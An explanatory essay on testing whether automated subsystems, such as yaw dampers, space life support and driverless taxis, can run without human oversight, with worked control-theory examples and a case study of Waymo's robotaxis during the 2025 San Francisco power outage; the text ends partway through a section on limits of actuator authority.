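# When a subsystem can safely run without a human: tests of predictability, sensing and control, and reliability

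## What it means for a subsystem to run without a human

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. Engineers usually automate a vehicle or plant one subsystem at a time. A subsystem is a part that performs one bounded function, such as holding a cabin at a set temperature or removing carbon dioxide from its air. It is fully automated when the machine senses, decides and acts without a person having to monitor or approve its actions. Some subsystems reached that point long ago, while others still need people after decades of effort.

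The yaw damper of a jet airliner is one subsystem that runs without a human. Aircraft with swept wings tend to fishtail and roll at high altitude, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association warns that this motion can grow until the pilot loses control. The yaw damper moves the rudder to suppress it. The pilot turns the damper on with a button, and the flight-training publisher Boldmethod advises keeping both feet off the rudder pedals after that. The damper can run unattended because engineers know the unwanted motion in advance, a sensor measures it directly, and the rudder can counter it.

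The water recycler on the International Space Station cannot yet run without a human, because its software and valves cannot find its faults or replace its hardware. It turns urine, sweat and the moisture in the crew's breath into drinking water, and NASA says the station's life support system can recover close to 98% of the crew's water. But controllers in Houston run the recycler remotely, and in July 2025 the astronaut Jonny Kim had to replace one of its tanks by hand, as Pearlman reported in *Keeping wastewater flowing into tomorrow's coffee* (2025).

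### The feedback loop

Both machines depend on feedback. A sensor measures some quantity, a decision rule compares the reading with a target (the set point), and an actuator such as a motor, valve or heater pushes the quantity towards the target. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats. One of the simplest examples in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) is the home thermostat. As the room cools, metal strips bend until they close a switch, which turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strips open the switch again.

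A thermostat knows only on and off. For processes that need continuous adjustment, engineers commonly use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If e is the error, meaning the set point minus the sensor reading, the controller computes a correction u from three terms:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

In a car's cruise control, e is the gap between the chosen speed and the actual one. When the car starts up a hill, the first term opens the throttle in proportion to the gap. That alone would leave the car a little slow, because closing the gap completely would also remove the extra throttle. The second term therefore adds up the gap over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at the chosen speed. The third term responds to how fast the gap is changing, which limits overshoot. Choosing the three weights (Kp, Ki and Kd) is called tuning, and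 a bad choice can make the speed swing up and down without settling.

Some automation has no feedback. A clothes washer with a clock timer runs through its steps whether or not the clothes are clean, which works because loads of washing are much alike. More sophisticated controllers use a mathematical model of the process they control. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of air traffic control, explains that such a controller sends the same command to the model and to the real process, predicts the state of the process from the model, and uses the difference between prediction and measurement to refine the model. This lets the controller act sensibly on noisy or delayed readings.

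A loop responds only to what its sensors register, whatever rule it follows. A thermostat in a sunny hallway will switch off the heating while the bedrooms stay cold, even though it measures the hallway temperature correctly.

### Automating a function and automating a vehicle

An airliner with a fully automated yaw damper still has pilots. To call a machine "automated" therefore means little until somebody names the function.

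Space life support uses many automatic control loops, but people still run the system. In Jones's account, each subsystem has its own controller to run its sequences, switches and continuous processes, and engineers take this layer for granted. Above it there may be supervisory control, in which a central computer changes the controllers' set points to keep the whole system within limits or improve its performance. Even then, Jones leaves major reconfigurations to the crew. NASA found supervisory control infeasible for the space station in the early 1990s, and people do that work. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes ground controllers who send most of the commands by following standard procedures, with some software on board for safety.

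Fully automating every subsystem does not fully automate the spacecraft, because the flows of water and carbon dioxide between subsystems also have to be coordinated. An assessor has to examine that coordination as a separate function.

A designer can also split a complex function and give only some of the pieces to the machine, as McDaniel notes in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a 1988 paper from a US Air Force research laboratory. His example is terrain following. The automatic system could fly a fighter fast and low over the ground, but its radar could not detect towers and wires, so the pilot had to look out for them and could use the system only in clear daylight. Avoiding all obstacles, which is the function a pilot cares about, therefore still required a human.

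### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried to rank the many ways a human and a machine can share work, from manual control to full automation. The best-known ranking goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulators. McDaniel objected that Sheridan's levels covered only decision-making and drew up his own list for the cockpit. The table gives Sheridan's 1987 version, which the National Research Council reprints, beside McDaniel's. Levels with the same number in the two columns are not equivalent.

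| Level | Sheridan | McDaniel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Computer decides everything and ignores the human | Total automation: needs no monitoring or response; operator may disable it |
| 9 | Computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Monitored: operator can watch, stop, restart or disable it, but not change it |
| 8 | Computer acts, and informs the human only if asked | Adjustable: operator can change settings while it runs |
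| 7 | Computer acts, then always informs the human | Optional consent: machine announces an action, waits a fixed time, then proceeds unless the operator overrides |
| 6 | Computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Consent: machine waits indefinitely for a "go" |
| 5 | Computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Optional path: machine lists options and waits for a choice |
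| 4 | Computer suggests one option | Informed: machine halts until the operator supplies data |
| 3 | Computer narrows the options to a few | Reprogrammable: machine runs on unless the operator interrupts to modify it |
| 2 | Computer offers a complete set of options | Operator aiding: machine supplies processed information only |
| 1 | Computer gives no help | Operator amplification: machine enhances the operator's own input |
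| 0 | (none) | No automation: operator controls continuously |

Neither list is a consistent scale of independence from the human. From level 7 upwards, Sheridan's computer always acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports. At McDaniel's level 3 the machine runs without pausing, yet this level ranks below three at which the machine stops and waits for the operator. A low level can also go with complete dependence on the machine. McDaniel put the Space Shuttle's flight control at level 1 because the computers only enhanced the pilot's inputs, although the craft was too unstable to fly without them.

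A function can also move between levels. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, discusses systems that pass tasks back and forth between pilot and machine as the workload changes. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. The levels are more useful to an assessor as a vocabulary than as a measurement.

The most useful disagreement between the lists is at the top. Sheridan's level 10 runs together two properties: the computer needs nothing from the human, and it accepts nothing either. McDaniel keeps them apart. His total automation asks for no monitoring and no response, and the operator can still disable it, as at every other level on his list. Full automation and manual override are therefore compatible. (The National Research Council describes McDaniel's level 9 as one that the operator cannot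 override, but his own definition says the opposite.)

Aircraft designers have automated much the same task but made different choices about how pilots can override it. The Airbus A320 automatically keeps the aircraft within safe flight limits, and according to the National Research Council, pilots can override this function only by turning off certain flight control computers. The Boeing 777 and the MD-11 have similar protection, but with "soft" limits that the crew can override.

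Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, builds a general argument on this separation, plotting automation and human control on separate axes. He blames the one-dimensional lists for the belief that more automation must mean less human control. His own exceptions, such as airbags and pacemakers, limit the argument because they act too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can disable such a device beforehand, which is a real override, but cannot correct it while it is acting.

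### What is left for a person to do

The job left to a person matters more than the level of automation in deciding whether a function can run without a human. That job may be to act, approve, monitor or be on call.

A person who acts performs part of the function, like a pilot who picks one of the computer's suggestions and flies it. A person who approves leaves the execution to the machine, which can't proceed until they say yes. A monitor watches a machine that proceeds without approval, and steps in if it goes wrong. The veto window at Sheridan's level 6 is monitoring rather than approval, because the machine proceeds unless someone objects, so the safeguard works only if somebody is watching. A person on call does other work, or sleeps, until the machine raises an alarm.

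Monitoring occupies a person even when the monitor appears to do nothing. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes such jobs as having very high responsibility and very little to do. McDaniel estimated that a pilot who watches an automatic function continuously can intervene in about one second, while a pilot busy with something else needs several, because he must first work out what has failed and what to do about it. At low altitude the aircraft may be lost in that time, so the pilot has to keep watching and the automation frees none of his attention.

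Being on call is the only one of the four jobs that fits the definition of full automation, and only if the machine can detect its own trouble, raise the alarm, and hold a safe state until the person arrives. A safe state is one the machine can maintain without causing harm. Anyone who must check a gauge to learn that the machine has failed is a monitor, whatever their job title. One subsystem can involve several of these jobs at once. For example, controllers in Houston act on the water recycler, and an astronaut is on call for its hardware.

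### The three tests

Three engineering traditions each help determine whether a function can run without people acting, approving or monitoring, but no single discipline gives a full answer.

The test of predictability comes from human factors research, which studies how to divide work between people and machines. A subsystem passes if its designers can state in advance what conditions it will meet and how it will respond to them. The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that designers cannot do this. The National Research Council argues that in air traffic control, no designer can foresee everything, so a controller's experience has to cover the rest. The argument weakens as the surroundings become more uniform. An elevator, to use Shneiderman's example, travels in a standardised shaft and can safely be highly automated.

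The test of sensing and control comes from control engineering. The sensors must reveal every fact that would change the right action, and the actuators must be able to carry out that action. Engineers call the formal versions of these requirements observability and controllability. Terrain following failed the first requirement because a wire across a valley changes the right action and the radar could not detect it.

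The last test, reliability, belongs to reliability engineering. A subsystem passes if the probability that it will do its job for the required time is high enough, given the consequences of a failure. McDaniel thought that the reliability of the automation and the criticality of the function should determine the level of automation more than anything else. He would not automate a critical function that can have neither a reliable backup nor redundancy (spare parts that take over from failed ones), and he advised designers to assume that a new subsystem will do worse than predicted. He also admitted that nobody had yet gathered the data to show how much automation a given reliability permits. An assessor who follows his rule will therefore lean toward less automation when reliability is in doubt, but has to set the threshold from the consequences of failure in the particular case.

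An assessor first names the function, then tests predictability, sensing and control, and reliability, in that order. Each test needs the result of the step before it. The conditions in which the subsystem will work determine which facts the sensors must capture, so the assessor has to know those conditions first. Reliability is a probability under stated conditions, so a failure rate measured on a clean test bench is a poor guide to the failure rate in a dusty cabin. The order also saves money, because the first two tests are mostly analysis and can rule out a function before anyone pays for thousands of hours of trials.

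The manual override comes after all three tests because it cannot make a function that fails one of them safe to run without a human. An override helps only if somebody notices when to use it, and a function that is safe only while somebody is ready to notice still has a human monitor.

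## Setting the function's limits and testing predictability

The tests need something definite to work on, so the assessor begins by putting the function in writing. The statement has five parts:

1. The function itself, as a result that somebody could check. "Keep the carbon dioxide in this cabin below a set limit" will do. "Manage the air" will not.
2. The decisions inside the function, including those that people make so routinely that no manual lists them.
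3. The worst harm that a wrong action could do.
4. The operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the subsystem has to work.
5. Every disturbance to expect within that domain, including faults in the machine itself and the loss of anything it depends on, such as power or a radio link.

Listing the decisions a function involves often changes how the function is defined. A yaw damper determines when the rudder moves and how far, but the pilot decides whether the damper should be on. "Damp the yaw while switched on" is an easier function than "keep the aircraft from yawing throughout the flight", so the same device could pass when tested on the first but fail on the second.

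The worst harm the function could cause determines how much work the other parts of the assessment deserve. Overlooking a disturbance that affects a home thermostat leaves someone cold for an evening, but if the machine can run over a pedestrian, the assessor should talk to people who do the job now and read incident reports from similar places. Stopping also counts as an action, because a machine that stops in the wrong place can do serious harm.

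### Goals and uncertainties

Control theory has a definition that closely fits this written statement. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals, G, under a set of uncertainties, U, if it can achieve every goal in G in the presence of every uncertainty in U without outside intervention. The uncertainties may lie in the system or in its surroundings. Calling a machine "autonomous" without naming G and U is like calling a design "optimal" without saying what it is optimised for. A goal can include a probability, so the definition does not require perfection.

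One of Antsaklis's examples is cruise control, which aims to hold a roughly constant speed despite uncertainties such as the slope, the road surface, gusts of wind and the condition of the engine. An ordinary cruise control works until the road becomes too steep. Antsaklis uses the term "operating region" for the range within which a system acts safely by itself. A designer can enlarge this region, for example by adding a camera that detects a hill early enough for the car to change gear.

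He also proposes a formula for the level of autonomy, L:

L = (measure of G) × (measure of U)

The formula can rank two machines with the same goals, because the one that copes with more uncertainty scores higher. It is less useful for deciding whether to leave a particular machine alone. For that, U has to include everything the machine will actually meet, but it need not be large. Antsaklis compares a train in an airport terminal with a car in a city. The train is far easier to leave alone, even though it needs a far lower level of autonomy than the car would. The table sets out the five-part statement for each, with the disturbances taken from his account.

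| | Airport train | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Carry passengers between fixed stations on schedule | Carry passengers between any two addresses in a service area |
| Decisions | When to open and close the doors, leave, brake and stop | The same, plus route, lane, speed and who goes first at each junction |
| Worst harm | Train hits someone on the track | Car hits a pedestrian, or stops in front of an ambulance |
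| Operating domain | One closed track | Public streets, day and night, in most weather |
| Disturbances | Mainly the uneven flow of passengers at each station | Traffic lights, sudden lane changes, pedestrians, weather that affects sensors and braking, "and so on" |

The words "and so on" are Antsaklis's, and he does not need them for the train. For a function to pass the predictability test, designers must be able to list every disturbance it could face, with a response to each. They do not have to know when a disturbance will come. Nobody can forecast the next gust that will hit an airliner's tail, but engineers can state how strong a gust the yaw damper must handle. If designers cannot complete the list, the assessor has to estimate how often unseen situations will arise, as part of the reliability test.

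Whoever writes U can make almost any machine meet the definition of autonomous by leaving out the difficult cases. The assessor should therefore compare the list with records of what has happened in the place where the machine will work, and should not accept a list that only the machine's designers wrote.

### What happens at the edge

Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, describes the domain as a "validity space". When engineers know a job well, they can write procedures for it, which a crew can follow or a programmer can turn into software. Procedures and software both work well inside the validity space, but Boy argues that their rigidity quickly leads to instability outside it, where somebody has to solve the problem from knowledge and experience. His argument counts against the common compromise of having an operator stand by the machine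 with a checklist. If the checklist covers the same conditions as the software, the operator adds little outside those conditions unless they know enough to depart from it.

Boy defines a function by its role, its context of validity and the resources it needs. His example is a postman whose role is to deliver letters, whose context is one neighbourhood during set hours, and whose resources include a bicycle and a bag. If most of his colleagues go on strike, he has to cover more streets for longer, until he needs helpers, whom he also has to train and supervise. Delivering a letter is no harder than before, but his resources are no longer enough for the larger context.

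An assessor should work out what the machine will do as it crosses each boundary of its domain. When a hill is too steep for a car's cruise control, the car gradually slows down and the driver notices. Other boundaries can be crossed without warning. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report on the design of airliner cockpits, cites the accident to a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, in which automatic devices reached their limits and either gave no warning or the crew did not notice. He also cites an Indian Airlines A320 that crashed while landing at Bangalore. Its automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was incompatible with safe flight in those circumstances, so an alarm that responds only to broken parts would miss a case like this.

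A narrow domain is easier to approve than a wide one with vague limits if the machine can detect the narrow domain's limits and stop safely when it reaches them.

### Billings's case for keeping the pilot

Billings wrote when automation could already do nearly all the continuous control of an airliner, and he asked why the aircraft still needed a pilot. He accepted that a machine could fly it from one place to another in ideal conditions, but argued that the weather, the aircraft and the automation are not fully predictable. Nobody can fully predict how severe a storm will be or where it will move. Aircraft sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, as in 1989, when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the crew had to crash-land at Sioux City. Automation can also fail unpredictably, and small anomalies can have effects that people must sort out on the spot, as in a 1980 breakdown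 of air traffic control around Atlanta.

Billings argued that even if engineers could model all this, nobody had built a computer that could cope with so much variation in real time. People can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw on analogies when experience does not cover a problem. He concluded that the pilot must stay in command, which requires being involved in the flight and informed about it.

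Billings's argument concerns a whole flight, and much of it is weaker when applied to one subsystem. A storm's path matters to whoever chooses the route, but the storm affects the yaw damper only as a series of sideways gusts, for which engineers can set limits. Billings acknowledged that computers could respond to new situations in "narrowly defined, well understood domains", and dividing an aircraft into subsystems is one way to create such domains.

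Mechanical failures are harder to keep out because they cross the boundaries between subsystems. At Sioux City, engine fragments disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls, so even a perfect yaw damper could not have moved the rudder. The damper's list of disturbances must therefore include the loss of hydraulic power, and the designers must show that the aircraft can manage without the damper or that something else can take over. On a normal airliner, part of their answer is that there are pilots. Designers who automate every subsystem and then remove the pilots can no longer give that answer, so Billings's argument applies again in full.

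Billings's argument for keeping a human in charge when conditions are unpredictable depends on the claim that people handle surprises better than computers do. That is an empirical claim from 1991, and better machines could overturn it. An assessor who keeps a person in charge because conditions are unpredictable should look for evidence that people in that job cope with the surprises in question.

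### Making the conditions predictable

Engineers often make a function pass this test by simplifying its surroundings. Antsaklis's airport train works because it runs on fixed rails in a place where passengers are very unlikely to cross them. Driverless metros apply the same idea across a city, using tunnels, viaducts and fences to keep people and vehicles off the track. Many stations also have platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Each barrier removes a disturbance that the train would otherwise have to detect and avoid.

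The international standard for urban rail automation, IEC 62290, grades lines by what staff still do. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab starts it and deals with emergencies. At grade 3, there is no driver, but an attendant travels on board. At grade 4, the train runs with no staff on board. Closing the doors safely and handling an emergency are therefore functions to assess separately from driving.

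Barriers do not protect against faults inside the train. In June 2019 a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people, because a wire that carried the direction command to the motors had broken. One accident cannot show how safe driverless lines are in general, but this one illustrates why Antsaklis counts uncertainties in the system as well as in its environment.

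Nuclear engineers have simplified a different problem, removing heat after a reactor shuts down. The fuel continues to give off heat, and older designs need pumps, electricity and sometimes prompt action by the operators to carry it away. Designs with passive cooling rely on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of warm and cool fluids. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after the accidents its safety case covers, without operator action, mains power or generator power, so a failed pump or a mistake in the first hour matters much less.

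Passive cooling makes one function of a nuclear plant predictable, and only for the accidents its designers considered. Operating the plant involves many other functions, and US rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a power reactor whenever it is running.

### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

A city cannot fence its streets in this way, so a driverless taxi has to cope with whatever happens on them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, an Alphabet company, was running driverless taxis there.

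Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes a car requests confirmation of its choice from staff before it crosses. As Axios explained in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the staff member advises on the safest action but does not drive the car, which then typically proceeds. Because a person sometimes approved the car's choice, crossing a dark intersection was not fully automated, even though the cars often did it alone.

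Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later testified that the cars got through the early stages of the outage without many problems, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. As the outage continued into the evening, more of the cars sent requests for help. Waymo says the requests formed a backlog and the delays added to the congestion.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If N cars each make r requests an hour, and each request takes m minutes to answer, the number of staff kept busy is

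N × r × m / 60

In an invented example, each of 1,000 cars needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes one person a minute to answer. Two people can handle the work. If a power cut makes each car need help four times an hour, the fleet needs 67 people. With fewer, the queue of cars stopped in the road grows for as long as requests continue at that rate.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

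SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Waymo's whole fleet was just over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas. The SFCTA figure may therefore count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

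Waymo had planned for dark signals and small outages, but its staff could not keep up when a third of the city lost power for hours. In Boy's terms, the role had not changed but the context had outgrown the resources, as it did for the postman. For every disturbance on the list, an assessor should ask what would happen if it reached all the machines at once, and whether the people who help them could keep up.

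Waymo suspended its service during the outage, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Its main change was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and later told the city about more training for its hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems.

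The update should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually disordered. Whether that is safe depends on how often the human's answer differed from what the car would have done alone, and an assessor should ask for that figure before accepting the change.

The state regulators responded more slowly. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission, which both issue permits for driverless taxis, said they were looking into the outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a commission conference in January spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now demand proof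 that the cars could handle an earthquake.

In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, and that let local emergency officials order driverless vehicles to leave an area and stay out. These rules address the hotline and blocked emergency scenes, but answering calls quickly does not by itself clear a backlog of cars.

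Waymo's cars were again part of a traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, a highly foreseeable disturbance. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In August the state nevertheless expanded Waymo's approved service area to include Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

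### Signs of a badly drawn domain

A growing list of exceptions suggests that the designers never completed their list of disturbances. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses displaying their stop signs. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 of its driving systems because, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026), the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. In June it recalled 3,871 after cars drove into construction zones on freeways.

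Any machine on the open road will encounter exceptions, and a company that reports its failures will have a longer list than one that hides them, so the assessor should check whether new kinds of failure become rarer as the mileage grows and whether the corrections last. California's DMV decided that Waymo's corrections had not lasted, and on 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered a closed section of Route 101, despite corrections Waymo had made after similar incidents in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That claim could be true and the DMV's decision still correct,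 because a good average over millions of ordinary miles can hide poor performance in rare conditions.

If people settle the hard cases and nobody logs their help, the machine can appear to handle a wider domain than it does. When San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to cars, the company's representatives declined to give it. Official reports may not show how much help people give either. In December 2025, Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described a draft of the state's new rules that replaced annual reports of disengagements (occasions when the automatic driving stops and a person takes over) with reports on system failures. A question that a remote worker answers promptly might not count as a disengagement or a system failure. The assessor should ask the operator for a log of every request, with its cause, the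 waiting time, the answer and whether the answer changed what the machine did.

The most dangerous limits are those the machine cannot detect. An operator can write "no flooded roads" into the operating domain, but the car will stay within that limit only if it can recognise a flood. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall notice for the construction zones, which The Washington Times (2026) quoted, gave two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. People can sometimes supply a missing boundary, as California's emergency officials now can by closing an area electronically, but only if they know about the hazard, which they may not if a road has just flooded.

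## Testing what the machine can sense and control

After listing the conditions a subsystem will meet, the assessor checks that the subsystem can sense and act on the decision-relevant state in those conditions. This state includes every quantity or fact that would change the right action. For a thermostat, it may be a single temperature. For an airliner's rudder, it includes how fast the nose is swinging, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and whether the pilot wants to turn.

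Control engineers have exact mathematical tests for part of what a machine must sense and control, and these can reveal a missing sensor or actuator before anyone builds the machine. But the tests apply to a model of the machine, so a correct calculation can be useless if the model leaves out a fault or fact. The yaw damper is simple enough to show both the tests and their limits.

### Observability and controllability

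The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the ideas of observability and controllability around 1960. A system is observable if someone can work out its full state from the sensor readings and the actuators' actions over a period of time. It is controllable if the actuators can move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

A machine can work out some quantities without measuring them directly. A car's speedometer readings and a clock are enough to calculate how far it has travelled along a road, but not where it started. Its position is therefore unobservable without another source, such as a satellite receiver. Similarly, one actuator can control several quantities if they affect each other. The engine and brakes control a car's position by changing its speed.

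Kalman's tests apply to a linear model, in which every effect is proportional to its cause:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of n quantities that make up the state, x' is the rate at which each is changing, u is the actuator's position, and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A (a table of numbers) describes how the quantities affect one another. B describes how the actuator affects them, and C describes how they affect the reading.

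To test observability, the engineer stacks the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if this stack has rank n. Rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others. To test controllability, the engineer places the columns B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side. The system is controllable if the resulting matrix has rank n. With two states, one sensor and one actuator, both matrices are two-by-two. A two-by-two matrix has full rank if its determinant, the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, is not zero.

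### Dutch roll

A yaw damper suppresses Dutch roll, a repeating cycle in which an aircraft yaws, slips sideways and banks. When a gust swings the nose to the right, the aircraft keeps moving along its old path for a moment, so the air meets it from the left. If the wings are swept, the left wing meets the air more squarely and produces more lift than the right wing, so the aircraft banks to the right. Meanwhile, the air pushes the tail fin to the right, which swings the nose back to the left. The nose overshoots, the air meets the aircraft from the other side, and the sequence runs in reverse.

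The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch describes the motion on a Boeing 737 in *Uncommanded roll, Boeing 737-236 Advanced, G-BGJI* (1998). One cycle takes just over four seconds at 200 knots and three seconds at 280 knots. The swings die out by themselves, and Boeing added a damper mainly for passenger comfort. Some other airliners, such as the Boeing 727, depend on their dampers much more.

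An invented model with two states is enough to show how a damper works:

b' = −0.06b − r

r' = 0.95b − 0.12r − 0.5d

The sideslip b is the angle, in degrees, at which the air meets the aircraft, and is positive when the air comes from the right. The yaw rate r is how fast the nose is swinging to the right, in degrees per second. The rudder angle d, also in degrees, is positive when the rudder pushes the nose to the left. The term 0.95b represents the fin turning the nose into the air, and the terms −0.06b and −0.12r represent the aircraft's natural damping. The numbers do not come from any real aircraft, and the model leaves out banking.

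If the rudder stays still, the model aircraft swings with a cycle of about 6.4 seconds, and the swings take about 7.7 seconds to shrink by half.

### The rank tests on a yaw damper

The damper on the 737 has a rate gyro, which measures yaw rate. It has no sensor for sideslip, so an assessor might suspect that half the state is missing. In the model, the sensor reads r alone, and the two rows of the observability test are:

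C = (0, 1)

CA = (0.95, −0.12)

determinant = 0 × (−0.12) − 1 × 0.95 = −0.95

The determinant is not zero, so the gyro makes both states observable. The second row gives the reason: the sideslip affects how quickly the yaw rate changes. Rearranging the model's second equation gives the sideslip directly:

b = (r' + 0.12r + 0.5d) / 0.95

If the rudder is centred and the yaw rate is momentarily zero but rising by 1.9 degrees per second every second, the sideslip must be 2 degrees (1.9 / 0.95). If the fin had no effect, the 0.95 and the determinant would both be zero, and the gyro readings would provide no information about sideslip.

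The columns of the controllability test are:

B = (0, −0.5)

AB = (0.5, 0.06)

determinant = 0 × 0.06 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

This is not zero either, so the rudder can control both states. It acts on the yaw rate first, and the yaw rate then changes the sideslip.

Controllability has a weaker meaning here than in everyday use. The rudder can bring the model aircraft to 5 degrees of sideslip with the nose not swinging, but it cannot hold the aircraft there, because the natural damping immediately starts to reduce the sideslip. The test also assumes that the rudder can move any distance at any speed. Passing does not show that the actuator is strong enough, since a rudder with one hundredth of the effect would still pass, with a determinant of 0.000025.

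### Feedback and timing

The simplest damper turns the rudder against the swing in proportion to the yaw rate. With the rule d = 0.8r, the model's second equation becomes

r' = 0.95b − 0.52r

The damping ratio describes how quickly an oscillation dies out. At 0 the motion never dies out, and at 1 the system returns to rest without overshooting. For this model, the ratio is the sum of the two damping numbers divided by twice the square root of the determinant of A. It is 0.18 / (2 × √0.9572), or about 0.09, without the damper and 0.58 / (2 × √0.9812), or about 0.29, with it.

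| | Rudder still | Rudder follows d = 0.8r |
|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Time for the swings to halve | 7.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of a swing after one full cycle | 56% of the original | 15% of the original |

These figures assume that the rudder responds at once. A correction that arrives a quarter of a cycle late no longer damps the swing, and one half a cycle late makes it worse. On the 737 at 280 knots, half a cycle is 1.5 seconds. Even a watchful pilot takes about one second to respond, by McDaniel's estimate, so a pilot who merely reacts to each swing would be a poor substitute for the damper. The pilot can still help by slowing the aircraft or turning off a faulty damper.

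### The pilot's intended turn

The rule d = 0.8r opposes every yaw, including one the pilot wants. In a steady turn of 3 degrees per second, a common rate in instrument flying, it would hold 2.4 degrees of rudder against the turn throughout.

Designers solve this with a washout filter, which lets quick changes through and gradually removes steady ones. One way to build it is to keep a slow running average of the yaw rate, m, and respond only to the difference between the yaw rate and its average:

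m' = (r − m) / T

d = 0.8(r − m)

A longer time T makes the average follow more slowly. If T is 10 seconds, the rudder still starts at 2.4 degrees against a sudden turn of 3 degrees per second, but its angle falls to about 0.9 degrees after 10 seconds and about 0.1 after 30. The average barely moves during one Dutch roll swing, so the damper works almost as well as before. In the model, the swings still shrink by half in about 2.4 seconds.

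The filter treats slow yawing as intended and fast yawing as unintended, without measuring what the pilot wants. The gyro's readings alone cannot show which yawing is intended, however they are processed. Suppose the pilot's command adds a constant push to the yaw rate, and uneven engine thrust adds another. If an engineer adds both to the model as extra states, their columns in the observability matrix are identical, so the determinant is zero. The engineer can work out the sum of the two pushes from the readings, but not how much of it the pilot intended.

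More sensors help a yaw damper distinguish deliberate turns from unwanted motion. According to Garmin's *Yaw Axis and Trim*, a page from the avionics maker on one of its flight control systems, the damper uses roll attitude as well as yaw rate to suppress Dutch roll, and lateral acceleration to coordinate turns. Roll attitude is useful evidence of a deliberate turn because pilots normally bank to turn, but that assumption can fail near the ground. In a crosswind, for example, a pilot may swing the nose quickly into line with the runway just before touchdown. Mark's *How It Works*, a short explanation for pilots, notes that pilots of large or swept-wing aircraft may need to turn the damper off for take-off or landing.

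People's intentions are easy to leave off a list of states because they are not physical quantities and no sensor measures them directly. An automatic insulin system, for example, cannot directly sense that its user is planning to eat unless the user announces the meal. An assessor should ask what each person near the machine might want from it, and how the machine would detect that.

### Limited authority and the off switch

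Designers also limit a damper's authority, meaning how far and how fast it may move the rudder. The AAIB gives the limit on the 737-200 as 3 degrees. Its *Avro 146-RJ85, D-AVRO* (2003) gives the limit on an Avro RJ85, a smaller airliner, as 2.9 degrees either way, about a tenth of the rudder's full travel.

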